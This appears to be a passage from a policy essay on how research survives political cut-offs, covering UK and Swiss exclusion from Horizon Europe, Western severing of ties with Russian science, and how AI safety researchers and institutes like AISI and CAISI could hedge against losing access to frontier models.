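British scientists won 56 of the ERC's Advanced Grants in the 2024 competition, ahead of Germany with 35, according to Science|Business' *UK expects Horizon Europe contribution clawback* (2025). Scientists can apply for these grants alone, so three years of weakened partnerships mattered little. But in July 2025 the Russell Group of research universities estimated that the UK was winning collaborative grants at only 60–70% of its level under the previous programme.

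In DSIT's figures, pillar two grew faster than pillar one, by about two thirds compared with about a third. But it started from a very low base, so it still had much further to go.

Small grants can help rebuild partnerships. In 2024 DSIT funded a scheme that paid British and French researchers to develop proposals together. Coventry University and France's atomic energy commission took part, and in 2025 they won a €2 million EU grant for research on clean hydrogen. One success doesn't show how well the scheme works, but meetings cost little compared with the grants a consortium can win.

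By 9 January 2026, the UK had 5,970 participations in Horizon Europe and had received €1.32 billion (Evroux, 2026). According to the minutes of a joint EU–UK committee, overall participation was similar to that in the last years of Horizon 2020 but below the UK's average for 2014 to 2020 (European Commission, *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes*, 2025).

### What the return cost

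The Commission put the UK's contribution at about €2.6 billion a year, which includes Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. The UK did not have to pay for the three years it had missed. At the same rate those years would have cost

3 × €2.6 billion = €7.8 billion

or about four times the estimated cost of the guarantee. Exclusion therefore saved the Treasury a lot of money, which is why a budget is a poor guide to what the country lost.

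Association is expensive while researchers are still recovering. On these figures, the UK paid more than €2 for every €1 its researchers won in 2024, even after allowing for Copernicus. British negotiators had expected a slow start and secured an automatic correction. According to Science|Business, the UK can recover money if it pays in at least 16% more than its researchers win. If the UK pays €100 and its researchers win €70, for example, the threshold is €70 × 1.16 = €81.20. The UK would then get back €18.80, assuming the correction returns everything above the threshold. The EU deducts the refund from the UK's later payments.

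The correction compensates the Treasury but does not repair partnerships. It may also weaken the government's financial incentive to help researchers recover. In the example, each extra euro researchers win reduces the refund by €1.16 until the UK reaches the threshold. The Commission was due to apply the correction for the first time in 2026. At the committee's meeting in December 2025, the British side expected the effect to be significant, but the two sides had still not agreed in writing how to handle possible errors.

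### The case for going it alone

The British government also prepared a permanent alternative. In July 2022 it promised to take over assessing unfinished applications if association failed, and to create fellowships as prestigious as ERC grants. In April 2023 it presented a fuller plan called Pioneer, worth about £14.6 billion up to 2027–28. Pioneer would have paid for fellowships, projects with international partners, business innovation and research facilities.

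Its main attraction was that the UK could spend the whole budget on its own priorities. In 2024 that would have given British researchers more than twice as much money as they won from Horizon Europe. For association to be the better use of the money that year, each euro won from Horizon Europe had to be worth more than two euros spent at home, before any refund. None of Technopolis's results shows an advantage that large.

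But the first year back was unusually bad for the UK, and Pioneer could not have reproduced the parts of Horizon Europe that British scientists missed most. A new British fellowship could match the size of an ERC grant, but its winners would not have competed against the rest of Europe. If a British programme paid British researchers to work with Germans, Germany would still have had to fund its own side. A later British government could also have cut Pioneer at its next spending review, whereas Horizon Europe has a seven-year budget.

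Universities preferred association. When Universities UK surveyed its members in spring 2026, 89% disagreed that a long-term commitment to an equivalent British scheme would be better. They have a financial interest in association, since they would receive EU grants without paying the UK's contribution. But they would also have been the main beneficiaries of a British scheme, so their preference is still some evidence for association.

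In nuclear fusion, the UK government chose to stay out of Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, and set aside up to £650 million for a British programme until 2027. The head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority welcomed the decision, though his organisation stood to benefit from it. A national programme is easier to justify in a field with a few large facilities than in one that needs patients from a dozen countries.

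### Switzerland's harder exclusion

Switzerland lost its place in the same year for a similar reason. In May 2021 its government abandoned negotiations on a general treaty with the EU, and the Commission then treated Switzerland as a non-associated country. The government also paid for Swiss researchers' part in collaborative projects.

The Swiss were worse off in one important way, because the Commission soon stopped accepting their applications for ERC grants. It expected the UK to associate, so it went on assessing British ones. The Swiss National Science Foundation had to run its own competitions instead, much as Pioneer would have done. Swiss scientists could still get large grants, but could no longer show that they had beaten competitors from across Europe. Most of the programme reopened to them in 2025, a year after the UK's return.

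Both countries lost access because of disputes unrelated to research, so their scientists could not have protected themselves by doing better work. For a small country that relies on a larger neighbour's programme, the chance of a shock (p in the break-even test) depends mainly on relations between the two outside research.

### The programme that starts in 2028

The UK may soon have to decide again whether to take part. The next programme will run from 2028 to 2034, and the Commission has proposed a budget of €175 billion. The European Parliament wants €200 billion, according to the European University Association's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026). In October 2026 Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, proposed €158.2 billion, as Times Higher Education's *Proposed Horizon Europe cuts will ‘endanger’ EU’s competitiveness* reports.

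Even the lowest proposal would make association much more expensive. If the UK's €2.6 billion a year grew in line with the budget, it would become

€2.6 billion × 158.2 / 95 ≈ €4.3 billion

or €4.8 billion under the Commission's plan. This is only a rough guide, because it includes Copernicus and ignores inflation. For comparison, the UK set aside £2.1 billion for Horizon Europe, Copernicus and the guarantee together in 2026–27, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Horizon Europe* (2026). In November, Times Higher Education's *UK ‘will have to cut research budgets’ to join Horizon successor* (2026) reported a multibillion-pound gap in the projected cost. Some researchers argued that the country should reconsider whether full association was worth it.

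Access is uncertain too. British and German universities have warned that proposed rules favouring EU participants could damage collaboration in key areas (Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026)). The European Parliament has suggested a "Trusted Partner" status for some associated countries. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, says in its *FP10 Position on Novel Association* (2026) that this would not fully solve the problem of slow negotiations. It wants a faster procedure for countries with a long record of taking part, and access to all calls by default.

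The delay matters because partners plan years ahead. The Russell Group says doubts about 2028 are already making some Europeans cautious about complex projects with British teams, according to Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group*. The group has joined Swiss and Canadian universities in asking Brussels for an easier path to association.

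The UK has asked for access from the programme's first day, but the EU says formal talks can begin only once the Council and Parliament have agreed the programme's legal basis. If the talks run past January 2028, the UK could revive the guarantee, provided the Commission again agreed to assess British applications.

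## What is lost when scientific ties are cut on purpose?

Western institutions deliberately cut their ties with Russian science after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, whereas British and Swiss scientists lost access to Horizon Europe as a side effect of other disputes. On 25 February the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany (2022), whose members include the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation, called for a freeze. Its recommendations, quoted by Ukrainet (2022), were to stop working with Russian state institutions and companies, keep German research money from benefiting Russia, and start no new projects. The German Academic Exchange Service also restricted its exchanges but said it would keep its long-standing partner institutions in Russia, according to a press release reposted by UdK Berlin.

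Also on 25 February, MIT (2022) gave notice that it was ending its programme with Skoltech, a research university in Moscow that it had helped set up about a decade earlier. Nine joint projects were under way, and each side would decide which to keep supporting, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022).

### Who could stay at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took almost three years to cut its ties with Russia. It suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, but scientists from Russian institutes kept working there. In December 2023 its member states decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, and CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian institutions would cease on 30 November 2024. The rule depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist at a German university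 could stay, while one at a Moscow institute lost access to the laboratory.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases cooperation with Russia* (Physics Today, 2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation in Dubna, and CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR. About 90 others found new employers in Europe or the United States. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government, and to those it needed to run the accelerator and experiments.

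In the last days of the agreement, fewer than 350 scientists still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them did not live in Geneva (The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024)). If we compare the 90 who changed employer with these 350, the change saved the CERN work of about one scientist in five, or a smaller share if others had already given up. In the break-even test, r for this hedge was therefore at most about 0.2.

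The long notice period helped CERN more than it helped the Russians. CERN's teams had time to pass the departing scientists' tasks and know-how to other institutions, and the research director, Joachim Mnich, thinks they mostly succeeded. CERN and its partners still have to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million in promised equipment and other contributions. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave got one more year of access to the data to finish their theses.

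### How many researchers left Russia?

Estimates range from a net gain of a few hundred people to a loss of thousands, mainly because they count different groups.

Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), a newspaper run by Russian journalists in exile, compared university staff lists from before and after the invasion. It identified 270 academics who had left leading universities in Moscow and St Petersburg, 75 of them foreigners. More than half had worked at the Higher School of Economics (HSE). The newspaper counted only cases it could confirm from public sources, so the true number must be higher.

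Novaya Gazeta Europe then tried ORCID, a register in which researchers keep their own profiles. *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) reports just over 600 moves abroad. The newspaper raised this to 1,600 because people often wait about a year to update their profiles. It then added 900 people who had lost a Russian post, listed a new country without an employer, or deleted their Russian jobs, for a total of 2,500. The newspaper calls this total conservative, but only the original 600 or so are observed moves, and someone who deletes a Russian job may still live in Moscow. However, only 20% to 30% of researchers at major universities are in the register, so the count could also miss many moves.

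Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, assigned each researcher to the country that appeared most often in the addresses on their papers. From 2022 to 2024, Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers per year. The method misses anyone who left and stopped publishing. Physics, computer science and mathematics lost the most researchers, and most emigrants went to Germany, the United States and Switzerland. Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan also became important destinations.

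From 2009 until the war, about as many researchers moved to Russia as left, or slightly more, according to Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers fleeing Russia*. Three years at Lovakov's rate add up to about 2.4% of researchers. That is far below the 15% of physicists whom Nazi Germany dismissed, though here too a headcount may understate the loss.

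*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) gives a much higher figure of more than 5,500 scholars who left Russia and published abroad in 2023 alone. But Ding defines a departed scholar as someone who has listed no Russian institution since 2014. Read literally, this definition excludes a physicist who published from Moscow in 2021 and fled in 2022, and includes people who left long before the invasion. Ding also reports that departures accelerated after 2022, but the data cover only two years of that period, too few to establish a trend.

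Official Russian figures show no net loss from migration. HSE's statistics institute (2025) cites a net inflow of 188 people with advanced degrees in 2022 and 324 in 2023, and a fall of only 0.5% in the number of researchers in 2023. But many people with doctorates are not researchers, and migration records may miss those who leave without telling the authorities. The number of researchers can also stay stable despite emigration if institutes hire beginners to replace experienced scientists. Lovakov, who found the net loss, also works at HSE.

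Surveys show more about motives than about numbers. Research Professional News reports that researchers in one survey cited technical obstacles to their work, the departure of others, a sense of "powerlessness" and the threat of "hostilities".

### Joint papers and Russian output

Russian scientists were already working less with the West before 2022. Ding tracked the international collaborations of scholars who had stayed in Russia. The share with Western and Northern Europe fell from 40.7% in 2013 to 35.0% in 2021, or 0.7 points a year, and then to 30.0% by 2023, or 2.5 points a year. If the earlier decline had continued at the same rate, the share would have been about 33.6% in 2023, so the additional loss was about 3.6 points.

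Deliberate cuts caused only part of this. Sanctions also made it hard to move money, equipment and people, which ended some projects that nobody had cancelled. The true effect may be larger, because many papers from 2023 report work that began before the war. Ding leaves out papers with more than 100 authors, which excludes most papers from CERN's largest experiments.

Collaboration with East and South-East Asia, mainly China, grew from 5.5% of the total in 2013 to 12.6% in 2023. Chinese partners can replace German ones in some projects, but not in those that need CERN's accelerator.

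The evidence on Russian output conflicts. Publications by Russian authors in international journals fell by almost a quarter in 2022, according to Re: Russia (2024). But HSE's institute counted 96,428 Russian author profiles in journals with an impact factor in 2023, up from 74,116 the year before. A 30% rise in one year is too large to come from new scientists. Most of the rise was in the least-cited quarter of journals, so the database probably began counting more of those journals. The institute warns that one person can have several profiles, because Russian names can be spelled several ways in Latin letters.

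### What the Arctic looks like without Russia

Russia has about half of the Arctic's land. The geographer Dmitry Streletskiy told AFP that Russian research stations there still collect data but do not share it (*Scientists warn missing Russian data causing Arctic climate blind spots*, 2024). The missing data includes temperature, snowfall, greenhouse gas emissions and changes in plants and animals, according to KQED.

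López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, estimated how much this distorts our view of Arctic conditions. They studied INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, with 60 locations in the study region, 17 of them in Russia. Since most of the Arctic has no station, they used eight climate models to estimate conditions across the whole region from 2016 to 2020, then compared the places that have stations with the region as a whole.

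| Median value in the models | Whole Arctic | All 60 locations | 43 locations outside Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −7.7 °C | −5.3 °C | −4.6 °C |
| Precipitation per year | 490 mm | 588 mm | 625 mm |
| Snow depth | 28 cm | 30 cm | 33 cm |
| Carbon in vegetation, per m² | 0.56 kg | 0.35 kg | 0.16 kg |
| Carbon in soil, per m² | 9.5 kg | 5.8 kg | 4.9 kg |

The network was biased even with its Russian stations, partly because stations in remote places are hard to supply and fund. Its typical location was 2.4 °C too warm, and removing the Russian stations raises this to 3.1 °C. So about three quarters of the temperature bias existed before the invasion.

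Vegetation, however, is much less well represented without the Russian stations. The typical station location had 62% of the plant carbon of the typical Arctic location when Russia was included, but has only 29% without it. About half of the network's stations in the northern forests were Russian, and no station now represents Siberia's vast forests. A scientist who treated the remaining stations as typical would also put the carbon in Arctic soil at about half its modelled value. Thawing ground can release that carbon, which would affect the climate worldwide.

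López-Blanco and colleagues also calculated D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of stations but only 40% of the Arctic were warmer than −6 °C, for example, the gap at that temperature would be 0.2. For vegetation, D rises from 0.12 to 0.21 without the Russian stations. This increase is as large as the change the models predict by the end of the century under very high emissions. Removing 17 stations at random would raise D by only about 0.02, because small samples match less closely, so most of the increase comes from which stations are missing.

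These figures show how well the stations' locations represent the Arctic, not how wrong any published result is. Scientists can partly correct for the bias by giving more weight to stations in under-represented conditions, but they cannot do this for Siberian forests without a station there. The loss may be partly reversible, because other scientists can fill the gap if the Russian stations keep measuring and later release their records.

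### The boycott after the First World War

Waldinger, who studied the Nazi dismissals, also wrote *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* with Iaria and Schwarz, which examines how an earlier break in scientific ties affected research. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers, and after the war they boycotted those colleagues.

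Scientists who cite the best new work also tend to write the best papers, but Iaria and colleagues explain on VoxEU that this may be only because leading scientists cite one another. The war and boycott cut scientists off regardless of their ability, so the team compared those who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research at home.

American biochemists, for example, had depended more on foreign work than American biologists. Their productivity fell by 33% relative to the biologists, according to the researchers' summary for LSE. The affected scientists also produced less work that led to Nobel nominations or appeared in patents. An earlier abstract of the study, Schwarz (2018), reports that productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

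The boycott therefore harmed the countries that imposed it. A boycott of Russia should harm the West much less, because Germany led many fields in 1914 and Russia leads few today. Most of the harm probably falls on Russian scientists who depend on Western research. The 33% figure does not apply to them either, since they can still read many foreign papers online. The West loses most where only Russia can supply something, such as Siberian measurements.

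### Was cutting the ties justified?

Supporters of the cuts point out that many Russian institutes publicly backed the war and that some do military research. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works at CERN, wants CERN to cut ties with JINR as well. She told Physics Today that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutions under foreign sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, goods for the military. Long before the invasion, American officials warned that Russia could use MIT's partnership with Skoltech for espionage and technology theft, according to ClickOnDetroit (2022). Cutting ties also shows solidarity with Ukrainian scientists, whose colleagues may be at the front or in exile.

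Opponents answer that the cuts harm the wrong people. Almost all Russian scientists work for state institutions, so a total boycott also punishes those who oppose the war and may push them to emigrate (CISRUS's *Russian Scientists Abroad*). Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works in Hamburg, fears that young physicists without access to CERN will turn to China or to military research. Others want to maintain scientific contact to promote peace, as CERN did with Soviet institutes during the Cold War. Gerson Sher, who spent fifty years promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow, rejects the comparison because this is "a hot war".

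These arguments support different measures. CERN condemned the invasion by suspending Russia's observer status, which did almost no harm to research, so it did not also need to send doctoral students home to express condemnation. The security argument can justify ending a whole partnership in engineering or computing, but it is much weaker for research on snow depth. The harm from cutting ties is also better documented than the benefits. The studies of emigration, joint papers and Arctic data do not test whether the cuts slowed Russian weapons research or changed anyone's mind about the war.

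### Can links between individuals survive?

As a compromise, many institutions tried to cut official ties while sparing individual scientists. The German alliance expressed solidarity with Russian scholars who were horrified by the invasion, according to Leopoldina. The compromise can work for two mathematicians who need only email, but it fails for an ecologist whose data belongs to a state institute or a physicist who needs a pass to CERN. Private contacts can also be dangerous, because the Russian government tries to monitor scientists' foreign ties and has prosecuted several physicists for treason.

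CERN's version of the compromise lets scientists stay at CERN if they find an employer outside Russia. This preserves their careers and projects but moves them out of the country, whereas Western donors in the 1990s paid Russian scientists to stay in Russia. People who want to weaken the Russian state may welcome this, but it is a loss for those who hope to work with Russian universities again after the war.

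Few emigrants seem to be going back. The Bell's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* reports that survey researchers found no more than 8% had returned since summer 2023, though the figure covers all emigrants, not just scientists. The 2025 and 2026 studies of researchers use data that end in 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show whether departures have since slowed.

JINR remains the main official link between CERN and science in Russia. CERN's user office says in *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* that the institute still takes part under the limits imposed in March 2022. The two cannot start new joint projects, and only scientists who were already involved may participate. Unless CERN changes these rules, the link will shrink as those scientists retire.

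## Which of these hedges could protect AI safety research?

Russian physicists who lost access to CERN could not build their own accelerator. Many AI safety researchers have a similar problem, because they study models that belong to a few companies, most of them American. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Some researchers test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon. Others study what happens inside a model, try to train it to behave as intended, or work on law and policy.

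### A small field that depends on a few companies

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy, according to the online reference page *Safety Research & Resources*. The count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so the true number is higher. The page also cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the large AI companies and universities.

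The technical researchers in the count work at 68 organisations, with an average of about nine at each, roughly the size of the German science departments in Waldinger's study. The technical field is growing by about 21% a year, so if it lost a tenth of its staff, it could replace them in about seven months. But the newcomers would lack experience, as new hires did at the Economic Research Service after its move to Kansas City.

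Much AI safety research takes place inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a British cluster that also includes the Centre for the Governance of AI and the testing firm Apollo Research. The companies pay for their own teams, while donors and governments support much of the rest. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, but software wrote much of that site, so the figure is rough.

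The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test new models for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Ten other countries have similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

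Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. CAISI has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, for which developers often reduced or removed a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Ordinary customers cannot find out what a model could do without its safeguards, so special access is these researchers' most important tool.

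Compute can be a smaller obstacle. In a test that AISI published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network. The median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Training a large model or studying its internals costs far more. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The British government has a £1.1 billion plan to gain more national control over such resources (SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). The plan could pay for computers, but it would not give AISI the right to test an American company's next model.

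### The shocks so far

In 2025 the British and US governments renamed their AI Safety Institutes and changed their tasks. The British institute stopped working on bias and free speech and concentrated on more serious risks, according to Crónica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*. The Trump administration turned the US institute into CAISI and told it to evaluate foreign systems as well as American ones (Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*). These changes affected the institutes' research topics more than their ability to do research.

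The shocks of 2026 did more damage. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February the government barred federal contractors from using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This threatened a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Neither action directly stopped safety research, but Anthropic pays for a good deal of it from its own revenue.

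CAISI also seems to have lost a director because of the dispute. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

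On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available (National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). It covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

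AISI lost access in September, when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, and the December test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the arrangement was working again. The US government gave security reasons for its actions in June and September, and nobody claimed that AISI's research was poor, so both actions count as political shocks.

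### Would it help to move?

Safety researchers and their published methods can move fairly easily. An experienced tester could teach a foreign team much as Norman Heatley taught Merck to measure penicillin. Most of the field's non-profits should also be easier to relocate than Central European University, because they are smaller and do not award degrees, so they do not need accreditation.

Dismissed AI researchers are also much less likely than German scholars in 1933 to need a rescue scheme. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the public could still lose these researchers' work if they joined the companies whose models they used to test.

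Access to the newest models is harder to move. An American company or the US government can withhold a model, much as the United States kept uranium and heavy water from the Montreal team. The June order was at first stricter than CERN's rule on Russia, which depended on a scientist's employer. A British researcher could not have regained access to Mythos 5 by moving to San Francisco or joining Anthropic. The later exemption made access depend on the employer, as at CERN, which gives foreign researchers a reason to work for American organisations. Key (2026) warns in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that repeated cut-offs could also make American companies less willing to hire in London.

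Moving an AI company would be harder still. While the June order applied in full, Anthropic could not lawfully have taken the two models abroad without an export licence from the government. A safety team that left the company could keep its shared know-how but would lose access to the models, internal data and computers. This matters because many safety researchers work inside companies.

The radar mission suggests that researchers can also protect their access by offering something their partners need. The Americans welcomed Henry Tizard's team because they needed the magnetron, and AI companies have a similar reason to work with AISI. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's usefulness did not prevent the September cut-off, though it may have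 made the companies more willing to resume testing.

Diplomacy helped too. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, attributed the American reversal to talks around a summit with King Charles III. But when Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

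### Money, courts and copies

Replacement money could protect CAISI better than it could protect AISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. A foundation could replace that amount far more easily than it could pay for a weather satellite. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has proposed giving CAISI $20 million a year, told Kratsios that it needs about $100 million, which would be much harder for donors to replace. A donor-funded successor would also need new agreements with the companies and have no right to use CAISI's classified testing facilities.

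AISI lost access in September despite being the best-funded government body of its kind. Funding did not restore British scientists' places in Horizon Europe consortia either.

Courts have acted faster for Anthropic than for Central European University, which waited three and a half years for a judgment. Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon's designation within a month and a final ruling within six months. In August, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

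But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but does not bar it from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic has challenged the ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). AISI would probably have a weaker case than Anthropic because it depends on voluntary access. Similarly, the groups that sued over the EPA's mapping tool lost because no law had required the agency to publish it.

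Copies can protect the field's software. AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running tests on models, and several other national institutes and independent testers already use it. If AISI closed, they could keep using their own copies. But outsiders cannot copy the assessments that CAISI is no longer allowed to publish, just as volunteers could not copy climate data that the government had never released.

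The tests go out of date quickly. The simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into was meant to be hard, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run they completed, so success rates no longer distinguish the two newest models. The copy of EJScreen needs new pollution data every year or so, but a test like this may need a harder version within months, and writing one takes experienced staff.

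### Can open-weight models replace access?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and neither its developer nor a government can switch off the copies. Researchers can also examine its internals and remove its safeguards without asking permission. For some work this is better than special access to a closed model, which may let researchers query the model but not examine its internals.

The main drawback is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models. AISI found that on cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were four months behind overall.

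A few months matter because models improve quickly. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. By several estimates from 2026, including AISI's and Anthropic's, this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks only about 30% as long as the best model can. The best model may therefore have some dangerous abilities that the one behind it lacks.

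Research on open-weight models also cannot show whether a particular closed model is safe. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in DeepSeek's model still has to check that the method works on Claude. Researchers could also lose access to new open-weight models. GLM and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing their best models, and MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese AI firms. Sanctions could make it legally risky to use these companies' later models, though existing copies would still work.

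### Most hedges are slow

France took about six months to get from Macron's appeal to its first awards for climate scientists. The UK spent three years outside Horizon Europe. If task length doubles every four months, it grows over those periods by

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times in six months

2^(36/4) = 512 times in three years

The second figure is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Safety research also does not necessarily become outdated as fast as task length grows. A method for reading a model's internals may work on many generations of models, while a test of hacking ability may be useful for only one. Still, a researcher who spent three years without access would return to very different models.

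The shocks also come with much less warning than before. Central European University had 21 months to prepare, but according to Key, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the June order. Nobody can set up a fellowship or negotiate a treaty that quickly, so a hedge against losing model access has to be ready beforehand.

### What if AI systems do the research?

Waldinger found that German departments suffered more from losing scientists than from losing buildings. This seems to favour spending money on people, but the finding may apply less to AI safety research, because AISI cannot build its own copy of Claude the way bombed universities could rebuild their laboratories.

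AI systems also do a growing share of the research. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, AI systems that work on how to make other AI systems behave as intended. In AISI's hacking test on a simulated network, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which are skills safety researchers also need. A team that loses access to the newest models may therefore lose some of its capacity to do research, as well as the models it studies. Access would then matter more than the evidence from the 1930s suggests.

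This argument has limits. The June order left Anthropic's older models available, so a team that lost the newest ones could have kept working, though more slowly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant. People also still have to choose the questions and decide whether to trust the answers, which is especially important if the researcher is a model of the same kind as the one being tested. The 1930s evidence on students may apply here too. If automated systems take over the work that junior researchers learn from, the field could have fewer experienced people to make these judgements later.

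### Should the field spread out?

Most of the arguments for spreading AI safety research across countries come from British politicians and writers. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove British scientists' access to key technologies (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's early access as patronage that depended on American companies and perhaps on the American government.

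US officials have made a narrower case for keeping control of testing at home. A senior official told Politico that the government reviews every new frontier model first because "they're American companies" (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is an argument for the US testing first, and it would allow AISI to test afterwards.

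The historical cases offer stronger arguments for concentration. Each additional organisation with access to a model without safeguards is another place from which someone could leak or misuse it. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos through an official partnership. Collins's work on lasers suggests that researchers learn a lot from working beside the people who built the thing they study. The field is also small, so if governments divided a few hundred technical specialists among a dozen national institutes, some teams might be too small to test a frontier model properly.

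These arguments do not rule out having a few strong teams under different governments. Security is a good reason to limit how many organisations receive an unprotected model, but it does not require all of them to be American. AISI, the larger of the two main public institutes, is already in Britain, so moving more people there would do less for the field's independence than giving AISI more reliable access to models. AISI can depend less on any one company by working with several. In September it had no access to Mythos 5.1, but it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Working with several companies would not help if the US government told every American company to stop giving AISI access, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner.

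### When is it worth preparing for a cut-off?

The break-even test can show how likely a cut-off must be before an institute outside the United States should prepare for one. Suppose that two thirds of its work needs unreleased models, and that a programme of research on open-weight models would save 40% of the work it would otherwise lose (r = 0.4). Suppose also that the programme costs 3% of the institute's capacity (c = 0.03). These figures are invented. If the institute loses access for one year out of three, then

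L = 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22

p = 0.03 / (0.22 × 0.4) ≈ 0.34

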